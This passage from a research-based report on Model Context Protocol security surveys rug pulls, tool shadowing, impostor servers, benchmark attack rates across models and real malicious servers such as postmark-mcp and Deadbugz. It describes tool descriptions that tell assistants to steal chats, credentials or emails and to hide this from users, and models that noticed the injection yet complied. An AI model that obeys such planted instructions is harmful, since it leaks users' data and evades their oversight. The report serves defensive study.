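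Li and Gao measured how common the conditions for such attacks were. In June and July 2025 they collected 67,057 server listings from six registries: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages. They did not include the official MCP registry. The total includes some repeats because several links can lead to the same code.

On npm they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. Two developers can independently write a server for the same service, so different maintainers don't necessarily indicate an impostor. But a user can't tell from the names which package, if any, the service's own company supports.

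An attacker may not need a lookalike name if the original name becomes available. Four of the six registries store mainly links, and more than 99% of the servers they list are on GitHub. Li and Gao found 1,379 broken links. For 212 of them, the GitHub account had disappeared and anyone could register its name, which GitHub permits 90 days after a deletion. An attacker who registered the name could recreate the server at the old address, and the registry's listing would lead new users to it.

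Another 304 listings could be taken over in a less obvious way. When developers rename their GitHub accounts, GitHub redirects the old links, so the listing appears to work normally. But the old account name becomes available, and if an attacker registers it and creates a server with the original server's name, the redirection ends and the old link leads to the attacker's code. In 139 of these cases, the developer had also resubmitted the server under the new account, so a user might find two entries for it, only one of them open to takeover.

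Li and Gao searched 5,659 setup examples on mcp.so and found that developers had exposed nine access tokens to their own GitHub accounts. These tokens work like passwords, and five were still valid in July 2025. An attacker with such a token could change a genuine server while keeping its name. When the researchers repeated the search after reporting the problem, they found only one token, and it had expired.

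Li and Gao measured opportunities for attack. They didn't register any of the abandoned accounts or publish servers to the registries, and their measurements don't show whether anyone else had. The measurements show that in mid-2025 a familiar name in a registry was weak evidence of who controlled the server.

### A harmless tool that later redirects messages

A rug pull and shadowing by description work well together because the rug pull gets a malicious description past the user's approval, and shadowing lets that description cause harm without the assistant calling the malicious tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the combination against a trusted server that let an assistant read and send WhatsApp messages.

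The attacker's server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. When the server first started, it gave the tool a harmless one-sentence description, which a user would see and approve. When the server started a second time, it supplied a different description under the same tool name, and the client didn't notify the user of the change.

The new description contained instructions for the model to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's phone number and, if it had already listed the user's chats, to include the result. As in the email experiment, it presented this as a technical requirement and discouraged the model from telling the user. When the user asked Cursor to send a message, the agent called the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the copied chats.

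Invariant says the attack can steal the user's entire chat history if it is in the model's context. The malicious tool's description specified the result of an earlier request to list chats, so the amount stolen would depend on what that request had returned. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the theft because the trusted server had already given the assistant the messages in readable form, and the stolen copy left as an ordinary message from the user's account.

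Cursor did ask for permission before sending, but a user could read everything visible in the dialog and still approve the theft. The dialog showed the recipient as a phone number, which is hard to check for someone who normally picks people by name. The message appeared to be just "Hi". The copied chats came after a long run of spaces, so the user had to scroll sideways to see them, and Cursor often hid the scroll bar.

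Invariant points out that confining the malicious server's code would not have helped, because that code played no part in sending the message. The attacker could also show the malicious description only briefly or only to certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

Invariant then tried the attack without a malicious server. It sent the target a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which entered the model's context when the assistant listed the user's chats. The assistant leaked the user's contacts only after the researchers changed the message to look like the end of one chat record and the start of something else. Invariant found this version somewhat harder and suggested that models may be less likely to follow instructions in a tool's results than in its description. If so, a publisher whose server is already connected has an advantage over a stranger who can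 only send the user a message.

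## How often do these attacks succeed in tests?

Published success rates for rug pulls and tool shadowing range from 0% to 100%. Most experiments measure whether a model obeys instructions in a tool definition that was malicious from the start, which leaves out the approval and the later change. Few test either attack directly. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares earlier benchmarks and papers and marks none as fully covering changes after approval. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) found every model it tested vulnerable to attacks on real MCP servers. One of its 20 attack types is a rug pull, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe its time-based scenarios as isolated scripts with fixed contents.

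### Direct tests from 2025 and early 2026

The February 2026 version of *MCPSecBench* reports separate results for rug pulls and tool shadowing. The researchers ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on Cursor with its default settings. An attack succeeded if it broke one of the benchmark's security rules, for example by making a tool do something unrelated to the user's request. The researchers counted refusals and technical failures, such as missing files, separately. A program entered the prompts and handled the approval dialogs, and a language model judged the outcome.

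| Successful attacks out of 15 | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug pull | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Shadowing | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Impostor tool with a nearly identical name | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With so few runs, 14 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to almost 100%.

In the shadowing test, the assistant called a trusted verification tool and then a second tool, which altered the verified result because of a malicious description. This differs from the redirected email, where the assistant never calls the converter. The researchers found that Cursor restricted repeated or sequential tool calls within a single turn, so the second step rarely happened. Cursor's low score therefore doesn't show that it detected the attack, though the researchers list the other 14 runs as refusals.

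Guo and colleagues ran each attack in their 2025 toolkit ten times. The rug pull succeeded eight times. Shadowing by description succeeded eight times against a weather tool and seven times against a tool called Fetch. A malicious replacement whose description claimed that the original was out of date succeeded eight to ten times against each of four tools. In the shadowing and replacement tests, a run counted as a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result its publisher wanted, even if no data left the user's machine.

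Li and Gao repeated the redirected-email attack five times for each combination of client and model. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and only Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop. The attack worked in most settings in the first three clients, with one failure for GPT-4o in Windsurf. They wanted to show that the attack was feasible, and they caution against treating their results as general success rates.

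Their separate tests of tool poisoning suggest that the client can affect how often attacks succeed, even when the model stays the same. A poisoned description made Claude Sonnet 4 misuse a tool from a connected server in one of five runs in Claude Desktop, three of five in Cursor, three of five in Windsurf and four of five in Cline. Five runs per client are too few to establish the size of the difference. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed them anyway.

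In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) call shadowing by description a "puppet attack", because the malicious server acts through a trusted one. In their example, a malicious description redirects cryptocurrency transfers to another address. They made 30 attempts against each of five models, and counted an attempt as successful if the model carried out the malicious task. The attack succeeded in 52% of attempts overall. It succeeded 27 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23 times against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21 times against DeepSeek-V3 and seven times against Llama 3.1 70B, while GPT-4o refused every time.

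Li and Gao's version of shadowing worked against GPT-4o in other clients, so the model's perfect score here doesn't mean it was immune. Song and colleagues concluded that models with stronger tool skills tend to be more vulnerable, and attributed Llama's low overall attack success rate mainly to its difficulty in using tools. But they recorded all 23 failed puppet attacks on Llama as refusals, which fits that explanation poorly.

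### Can users spot the malicious server?

Song and colleagues also studied 20 people, 18 of whom had some familiarity with MCP. The researchers built an imitation directory of 13 servers. Four were malicious, including one for shadowing and one for a rug pull. They asked participants to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant, without mentioning that some were malicious. Participants chose about three each, and 15 of the 20 included at least one malicious server. Three servers chosen at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance at avoiding them.

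The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person, a developer with security experience, found all four, while eight people found none. Fourteen relied mainly on reading source code. When the researchers identified the malicious servers and asked how each attack worked, five people correctly explained the shadowing attack and only one explained the rug pull. Reading source code is a poor way to detect a rug pull, because the version available before installation may be harmless.

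Approval prompts may not make up for this. Nine participants admitted that they stopped checking warnings and permission requests closely after using MCP a few times. Five routinely turned on automatic approval. One, who worked in development and security, described checking the first couple of times and then approving everything by default.

Fourteen participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances could increase their trust. To test whether such assurances were reliable, Song and colleagues submitted a server to three real directories in 2025. Its code disguised one function as another, and its documentation said that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and Glama labelled it safe to use. A scan for harmful actions would have found nothing, because the disguised function was harmless, but reading the documentation would have revealed the server's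 purpose.

### Newer models

Some newer successors to the models in the 2025 tests resist hidden instructions much better. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They ran each model through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building AI applications) and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. They used 45 attack scenarios in each setup, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Each test connected a malicious server and a trusted one that had five tools for files and web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a folder that those tools could read.

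The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 combinations that produced a valid result. Most of these successes were calls in which the assistant tried to contact the attacker's address, send the secret or read a planted file. The attacker's web server received a request in 742 cases, and the request contained the secret in 255 of those, so theft was confirmed in 2.8% of valid tests.

That lower figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the successes, the assistant called a tool on the malicious server. The test version of that tool recorded the call and forwarded nothing, but in a real attack the server's operator would already have whatever the call contained.

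The study has no separate success rate for rug pulls. Attacks in its "semantic shadowing" category succeeded in 29 of 208 tests (13.9%). Some other scenarios also included instructions for the assistant to misuse a trusted tool, so this figure doesn't cover all the shadowing in the study.

The choice of model made a large difference across the 45 scenarios:

| Model | Success rate of the attacks |
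|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call, a pattern Li and Gao had also seen in Gemini.

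An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, had suggested that more capable models might be easier to attack, according to the summary in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). MCPTox ran 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real servers, and its highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that MCPTox counted calls that a model intended to make, while their own study counted an attack only if the call went out or the attacker's server received a request. Their results for Anthropic's models show that more capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable to hidden instructions.

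None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 tests before the model was involved. Excluding those tests, its rate was 25%. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls. The researchers warn against choosing AG2 for security on that basis, since the model still attempted the calls.

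The test code also affected what happened when two tools had the same name. Five frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of them, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition. A client that kept the trusted definition could have had a lower attack success rate with the same model.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks that use the tools web pages offer to AI assistants, comparing older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Two attacks that exploited the protocol led the older models to call the malicious tool every time. The newer models called it in 94% of tests for one attack and 100% for the other. Of the five attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, three had a lower average success rate against the newer models and two had the same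 rate.

### Why one model can score both 1.5% and 71%

Shaikh and Montaruli recorded a 1.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.8. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who tested servers that return correct results at first and altered ones later, recorded 70.9% against the same model. The two studies measured different things:

| | Shaikh and Montaruli | Rostamzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main method of attack | Instructions to the model, mostly in tool descriptions | False or missing information in a tool's results |
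| Definition of the tool | Malicious from the start in most scenarios | Unchanged and harmless |
| What counts as success | A harmful call goes out, or the attacker's server receives a request | The final answer adopts the attacker's version |
| Tests included | All with a valid result | Only those in which the model received an altered result |
| Servers connected | One trusted, one malicious | One, which turns malicious |
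| Success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 70.9% |

The first study mainly tests whether the model follows instructions from a tool's publisher, while the second mainly tests whether it accepts the output of a tool it correctly chose to use. Attacks that returned real data about the wrong thing, such as the exchange rate for another currency, succeeded in 90.6% of the relevant tests across six models.

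The average success rate in the second study was 69.5%, based on 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. GPT-5, the most resistant model, had a rate of 60.2%. Some of these successes depended little on deceiving the model. When the server returned empty results or stopped responding, the attack succeeded in at least 94% of tests for every model, because no model can supply data that the server withholds.

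Sudden attempts to steal secrets succeeded in 5% to 11% of tests, depending on the model. When the server instead collected small pieces of information over many calls, it succeeded in 54.8% of tests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% against GPT-5. The samples were small, but these results show that the 1.5% from the other study isn't a general measure of how well Opus 4.8 protects secrets.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the initial accurate results make the model more likely to accept a later false one. Their figures don't isolate this effect, because a model might accept the same false exchange rate on the first call. They describe a next experiment that would vary when the server turns malicious and measure the effect on the attack's success.

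The two studies don't show how much human approval would help. A person who read each proposed call might stop an email to an unfamiliar address, but would have no reason to suspect that a correct-looking call to a converter will return a false result. Guo and colleagues found that their agent could read and create files without confirmation but needed the user's permission to run code. Attacks on files succeeded in nine or ten of ten runs, compared with seven or eight for attacks that injected commands or ran code. They attribute the difference partly to these permissions.

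Another limitation is that Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, which were based on published techniques. They acknowledge that some models may have encountered similar attacks in training. A real attacker could also keep changing the wording until an attack worked. Shaikh and Montaruli cite AdapTools, which adapts its attacks and had 2.13 times the success rate of fixed ones. They also cite MCP-ITP, an automated method for shadowing by description, which reached a success rate of 84.2%, compared with 13.9% for their own shadowing category, though the tests also differed in other ways.

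Connecting more tools could raise or lower the success rate. With dozens of tools, a client that loads definitions only when needed might never show the model the malicious definition. But a larger collection also gives an attacker more trusted tools to misuse and more names to imitate. Tests with one or two servers provide little evidence about which effect is stronger.

A low rate also doesn't tell a user how often the attack would work over months of use, because repeated attempts aren't independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result. A description that fails against a particular assistant will probably fail again, and one that works may redirect email after email. A user therefore can't work out the risk over 100 emails by treating each one as an independent 1.5% risk, which would give a 78% chance of at least one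 successful attack.

### What a rug-pull success rate measures

A rug pull has to pass two stages. The changed tool must get past the client without being blocked or flagged to the user, and it must then cause harm. The overall success rate is therefore:

P(success) = P(change gets through) × P(harm | change gets through)

If the client never checks for changes, the first probability is 1. *MCPSecBench* attributes its high rug-pull rates to clients that checked the server when it connected but not afterwards. In the same benchmark, Claude Desktop's resistance to direct prompt injection gave it little protection against rug pulls. It refused all 15 direct injections, but the rug pull succeeded 14 times.

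Song and colleagues didn't test rug pulls separately because they reasoned that a tool description, once changed, works like any other malicious description. That is reasonable for the stage after the change, but it leaves untested how the client handles the change.

A better model can reduce the second probability in some cases. For example, if the converter's new description tells the assistant to copy an extra recipient on every email, a model that refuses can prevent the harm. But if only the converter's code has changed, there is no instruction for the model to refuse, so the most resistant model in the July 2026 tests would make the same call as the least resistant one.

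A better client can reduce the first probability with any model. A client that blocked every changed description would stop the extra-recipient attack even with Amazon Nova Pro, the model against which attacks succeeded most often in those tests. It would still miss a change made only in the converter's code.

Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks compared a tool's new description with the old one. All of them requested the tool list at most once per session, so a new description could arrive at the start of the next session without a warning. The researchers reported the rug-pull problem to the maintainers of the MCP developer kit, who rejected the report and replied that the protection was "host-side review of tool calls".

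The researchers sent four other reports about related weaknesses, which the recipients also rejected. LangChain, which makes one of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on information from servers unchanged. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, the company behind Haystack, expects users to vet servers themselves.

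## How often do published tools change?

A client that compared each tool's new definition with the approved one would flag many rug pulls, but also every ordinary update. The value of its warnings depends on how often honest publishers change their tools. Researchers have counted changes in the official MCP registry and in published packages, but the rates they report differ widely because they counted different things.

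### Changes in the official registry

Kraishan downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026, eleven months after its earliest record. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had more than one version. Because Model Context Protocol requires a new version for any change to a record's details, Kraishan could find changes by comparing each version with the next.

The comparison covered each server's short description, packages and remote addresses. At least one of these changed for 4,547 servers, or 51.1% of those with several versions and 21% of the registry.

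| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Description changed | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the identifiers in the record stay the same while the text or the destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed silently. But about nine in ten of those had rewritten their registry description, which is a summary of the whole server, limited to 100 characters, and not the tool description that the model reads.

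The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more relevant to rug pulls, even if most of the moves were routine. A few publishers release new versions constantly, and one server had 1,159, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons barely changed the share that moved.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This is true only for someone who installs a server on the day it first appears. If the converter's publisher corrects a wrong address an hour after listing it, a user who connects a month later is unaffected.

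The registry has also grown quickly since the census. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 49,562 current records in October 2026. They retrieved the histories of 991 remote servers from a random sample, and 581 of these had first appeared after late August. Kraishan's figures may not describe these newer servers.

### How likely is a record to change within a month?

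A user who has already connected a server needs to know how likely it is to change from now on. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* comes closer to answering this. It used 120 snapshots of the official registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. For each server, it compared fingerprints of the whole record and of the description alone with those from an earlier snapshot.

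| Time since the starting snapshot | Any part of the record changed | Description changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 89-day figures are the least certain because only servers from the small early registry had been listed long enough to measure. All the rates are far below Kraishan's 51.1%, mainly because they include servers that never published a second version and cover weeks rather than a server's whole history.

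Changes were also concentrated in a few servers. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed during the study, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. This makes a daily average misleading. On a typical day, 1.465% of records changed. If each day's changes affected servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

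The measured share was a third of that because the same busy servers kept changing. One user might therefore get no alerts for months while another gets several a week from a single server.

New servers changed most often. Servers that the study followed for at least ten weeks had 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week and 6.9 in their tenth. A user who waits a few weeks before connecting a new server would avoid many of the early corrections, but an attacker can also delay a malicious change until after that.

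The study found that saving effort by re-checking only the servers that have changed most often in the past works poorly for catching changes to descriptions. Re-checking the top 5% would have covered only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% once new arrivals were included.

Past changes help somewhat to predict later ones. A server whose description changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of another description change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only 5% of servers had an earlier description change, and about half of the later changes came from new servers with no history.

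The study recommends re-checking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, which would have meant about 39 checks a day across the registry in July 2026. It also recommends re-checking the whole registry periodically. Doing this weekly would take about 2,700 checks a day.

### Changes in the tools themselves

Neither study captured the edits that matter most in a rug pull, such as a new instruction in the description of `convert_units` or the added `context` argument, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. To find such edits, researchers have to get old releases of the servers and examine the tools in each.

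*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm. By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools in a server's first version had changed and another 22.1% had been removed. The most common changes were edited tool descriptions and new tools. A client that alerted users to every new description would therefore often flag routine updates.

Updates made without malicious intent can still make AI agents worse at their tasks. Liu and colleagues had a language model write realistic updates to 123 servers, then gave agents the same tasks before and after the updates. GPT-5.4's score for completing the tasks fell by 13.7%. An alert about an honest update may therefore help a user work out why the assistant has started making mistakes.

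Ameur and colleagues compared input schemas between successive releases of 39 packages. Across the 604 releases, they found 1,197 schema changes, counting each tool separately. In another 807 cases, only a tool's description or title changed.

Of the 1,197 schema changes, 580 were backward compatible, so a check for compatibility alone would not flag them. But 412 of those let the tool accept something new, and in 129 cases the schema began to accept unlisted arguments, the first step of the two-step widening described earlier.

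Most of this new freedom had little to do with authority, but at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument that carries authority, as defined earlier. The researchers had to judge this by hand because an automatic check based on argument names flagged 84 changes, only 66 of them correctly, and missed ten others.

The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, and two accounted for 62 of them. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. The official reference servers had no flagged changes. Ameur and colleagues don't present their figures as rates for MCP servers in general. They chose the official servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party packages on npm, and included no remote servers.

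Even pinning a server's version doesn't guarantee that its tools stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 tools changed their responses over eleven weeks without a change in version number.

Remote servers also disappear often. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of 464 live servers were unreachable three days after they were found. Among the 1,000 registry entries that Wang and colleagues tested in October 2026, unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119 in a month. A client has to decide whether a server that returns after such a gap still has the user's approval. In the registry itself, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* counted 778 cases in which a record vanished and came back, and in 43 of them the record had changed.

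### Do servers that change have more security problems?

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness, using 31 text patterns. Among the servers with several versions, those that had changed silently had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. For example, if 10% of the other servers had a serious finding, about 25% of those that changed silently would have one.

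The ratio doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both may come from a careless development process. The amount of code could also explain part of the link, since larger projects may publish more versions and give the scanner more text to match. Kraishan found separately that servers with more code files had more serious findings, but the 2.96 ratio isn't adjusted for size.

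Most of the serious findings were also unrelated to rug pulls. They concerned settings that leave a server open to anyone on the network. An attacker might use such a setting to take over the converter, but the setting is not evidence of its publisher's intentions.

Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 of them (56%) to be real. The share that were real ranged from 93% for software libraries without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a tool's arguments. Kraishan also checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and found a real problem in two. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. All of these judgements came from one person.

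A server's GitHub stars, which users often treat as a sign of quality, had almost no correlation with its number of findings (0.008). The most popular tenth of servers had fewer serious findings than the least popular tenth, but there was no steady trend in between. Popular servers also tend to have more code, and when Kraishan adjusted for code size, age and a few other features, servers with more stars had lower odds of a serious finding. But all these features together explained very little of the difference between servers.

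### The search for poisoned tools

The scanner found no overt tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. It searched tool descriptions for instructions to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read files containing credentials. From this result, Kraishan calculates with 95% confidence that at most 0.027% of servers, or about four in 14,353, contain such poisoning.

The true limit is probably higher. The calculation counts every server, but the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. With that smaller number, the limit is about 0.09%. The manual checks can't show how many poisoned descriptions the scanner would miss, because the sample contained none. Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner would miss disguised instructions.

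The scanner also read code on GitHub, not the definitions that running servers send to clients. If the converter downloaded its description from a website, the malicious text would never appear in the repository. The scanner also couldn't detect a rug pull that a publisher had planned but not yet carried out.

*Exposed by Design* tested live servers in July 2026 and got a very different result, flagging 47 of 414 for tool poisoning. But this category also includes tool lists that changed between two requests and tests for planted tools, so the number of poisoned descriptions could be much smaller. The study didn't measure how many of its automated findings were false alarms. In 2025, Li and Gao found few suspicious tool descriptions in four other registries. Overt poisoning therefore seems rare in public listings, though these searches could have missed better-hidden cases.

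### How many alerts would a user see for each attack?

None of these studies measured what share of changes to approved tools are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 1,000 is harmful and the client alerts the user to every change. The user would then see, on average, 1,000 alerts for each attack. If the user's tools changed five times a week in total, it would take almost four years to receive that many alerts.

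By then the user would have approved hundreds of harmless updates and might no longer read alerts carefully. In Song and colleagues' user study, nearly half the participants stopped reading permission requests carefully.

Suppose a more selective client flags 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 changes, 10 would be harmful. The client would flag nine of those and miss one, and it would also flag about 500 harmless changes. The user would see about 57 alerts for each attack detected.

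In general, if p is the share of changes that are harmful, d the share of harmful changes that the client flags, and f the share of harmless changes that it flags by mistake, then:

alerts per detected attack = 1 + f(1 − p) / (dp)

| Assumed share of harmful changes | Alerts per attack if the client flags every change | Alerts per detected attack with the selective client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.5 |
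| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 56.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 556.5 |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms lowers the number of alerts much more than improving detection does. If one change in 1,000 were harmful, a client that detected every attack would still produce about 51 alerts for each attack detected. Halving the false alarms while keeping detection at 90% would reduce that to about 29.

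A client can also reduce interruptions by grouping its alerts. If it asked about each tool separately, an update like the phone-automation server's could produce 37 alerts about the same two arguments instead of one. The number of alerts also depends on what the user has connected. Someone with only the mail server and the converter might see a handful a year, few enough to read each one properly.

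## Have attackers used these methods against real users?

Attackers have used rug pulls outside the laboratory. In several cases since September 2025, a published server worked properly at first, then an update made it steal data or give an attacker control of the user's computer. The reports rarely identify victims. The evidence for shadowing comes almost entirely from experiments, such as Invariant's test with WhatsApp.

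Security companies also use the term "rug pull" for fake servers that were malicious from their first release, and for flaws that researchers reported without evidence of any attack. Neither involves an attacker changing a tool that a real user had already approved.

### A mail server that copied every email

Postmark sends emails, such as receipts and password resets, for other businesses. It had an MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published the server on npm. Another developer copied the code and published it there under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025).

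Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the copy were clean. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. Koi found no other change, so the assistant called the same tool as before and received the same confirmation.

In the running example, the malicious server would be the mail server instead of the converter. The email to Dana would arrive as usual, and a stranger would receive a copy. The assistant could not detect the extra recipient because the server's code would add it after receiving the call.

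The package was clean for only about two days. The developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). Postmark said the attacker had built trust over 15 versions, and Koi warned that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

The package was an impersonation for every user, because it offered a stranger's copy under Postmark's name. It was a rug pull only for people who installed a clean version in those first two days and later updated. Anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 or later had a malicious server from the start. The package had 1,643 downloads, but this figure doesn't show how many people were in each group.

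The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reported about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% of them, or about 300, represented organisations actively using the server. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. None of these numbers comes from a count of stolen emails, and one organisation may download a package many times.

Later accounts gave larger figures than Koi's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* refers to 15,000 users who downloaded the server, ten times Koi's weekly figure. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack*, a page from a company that sells protection against such attacks, repeats a claim of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day for each of about 500 organisations, but Koi's figure was the total for all of them. A product director at ReversingLabs, another security company, suggested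 that the attack may have been only a test, because the genuine project had just two stars on GitHub.

The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new downloads, but copies already on users' computers could keep sending emails to the attacker.

### Other servers that turned malicious in an update

Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* dates the discovery of a second case to 1 October 2025, within a week of Koi's report. The package `mcp-runcommand-server` let an assistant run commands on the user's computer, and Koi found that it had been installed hundreds of times. From version 1.0.6 it also contained a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

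Koi found two such connections, one of which opened during installation, before any assistant could call the tool. The tool still ran the user's commands and returned the correct output, so ordinary testing would have revealed nothing wrong.

An attack can also reach users through a genuine publisher. Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark, makes software for testing connections between programs and publishes its own MCP server. Versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of that server's package contained malicious code in November 2025, according to *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading attack on npm packages, had infected them. A later wave of the attack infected versions 0.9.1 to 0.9.5 of another MCP server, `@squawk/mcp`, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3448*.

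These infected updates count as rug pulls for anyone who had approved an earlier, clean version. The attackers didn't need to impersonate anyone, since Postman's users had installed the real server. But the attacks also infected many packages unrelated to MCP, so they aren't evidence that the attackers were specifically targeting AI assistants.

### A server that rewrote its tool definitions

In all these cases, the attacker changed a package's code. In a campaign in August 2026, the attacker changed the tool definitions, much as Invariant had done in its WhatsApp experiment. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called `productivity-suite`, which offered one tool to format text and another to summarise it. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign.

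The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed its tool definitions and the text of the ready-made prompts that an MCP server can also supply. The new text instructed the assistant to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. Pillar's researchers confirmed the change by sending harmless text to the live server and comparing its responses with the published source code.

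A reviewer who made only one or two calls would have seen nothing suspicious. The server also declared that it would notify clients when its tool list changed, which could have prompted a client to fetch the malicious definitions sooner. The July 2026 specification bans tool lists that change as a side effect of earlier requests, but a malicious server can ignore that rule.

The campaign also came close to shadowing by description, because the server's own tools only handled text. To read the user's keys, the assistant would have needed other tools, such as its built-in file access.

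The attacker tried to distribute the server through pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). On 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden program on the developer's computer, and two were submissions to lists of servers. If a project had accepted such a change, developers using its settings could have connected to the malicious server.

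When Pillar checked, none of the projects had merged the changes through GitHub. Nineteen requests were closed and four were still open. Fogel names no victims, so Deadbugz is a confirmed attempt at a rug pull with no known success.

### A flaw that tied approval to a name

A client can make rug pulls easier by recording too little about what the user approved. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, found such a flaw in Cursor, which they call MCPoison. The title of their report, *CVE-2025-54136*, is the flaw's number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

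A software project can include a settings file that lists the servers Cursor should start. An entry for the converter could look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "unit-converter": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["unit-converter-mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

Cursor prompted for approval when a developer first opened a project with this entry. It tied that approval to the name `unit-converter` and didn't check whether the command or its arguments had changed. Anyone who could edit the shared project could replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without another prompt.

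In their test, the researchers got a harmless command approved and then replaced it with one that gave them remote control of the computer. The new command ran every time the victim opened the project, so the attacker could regain access.

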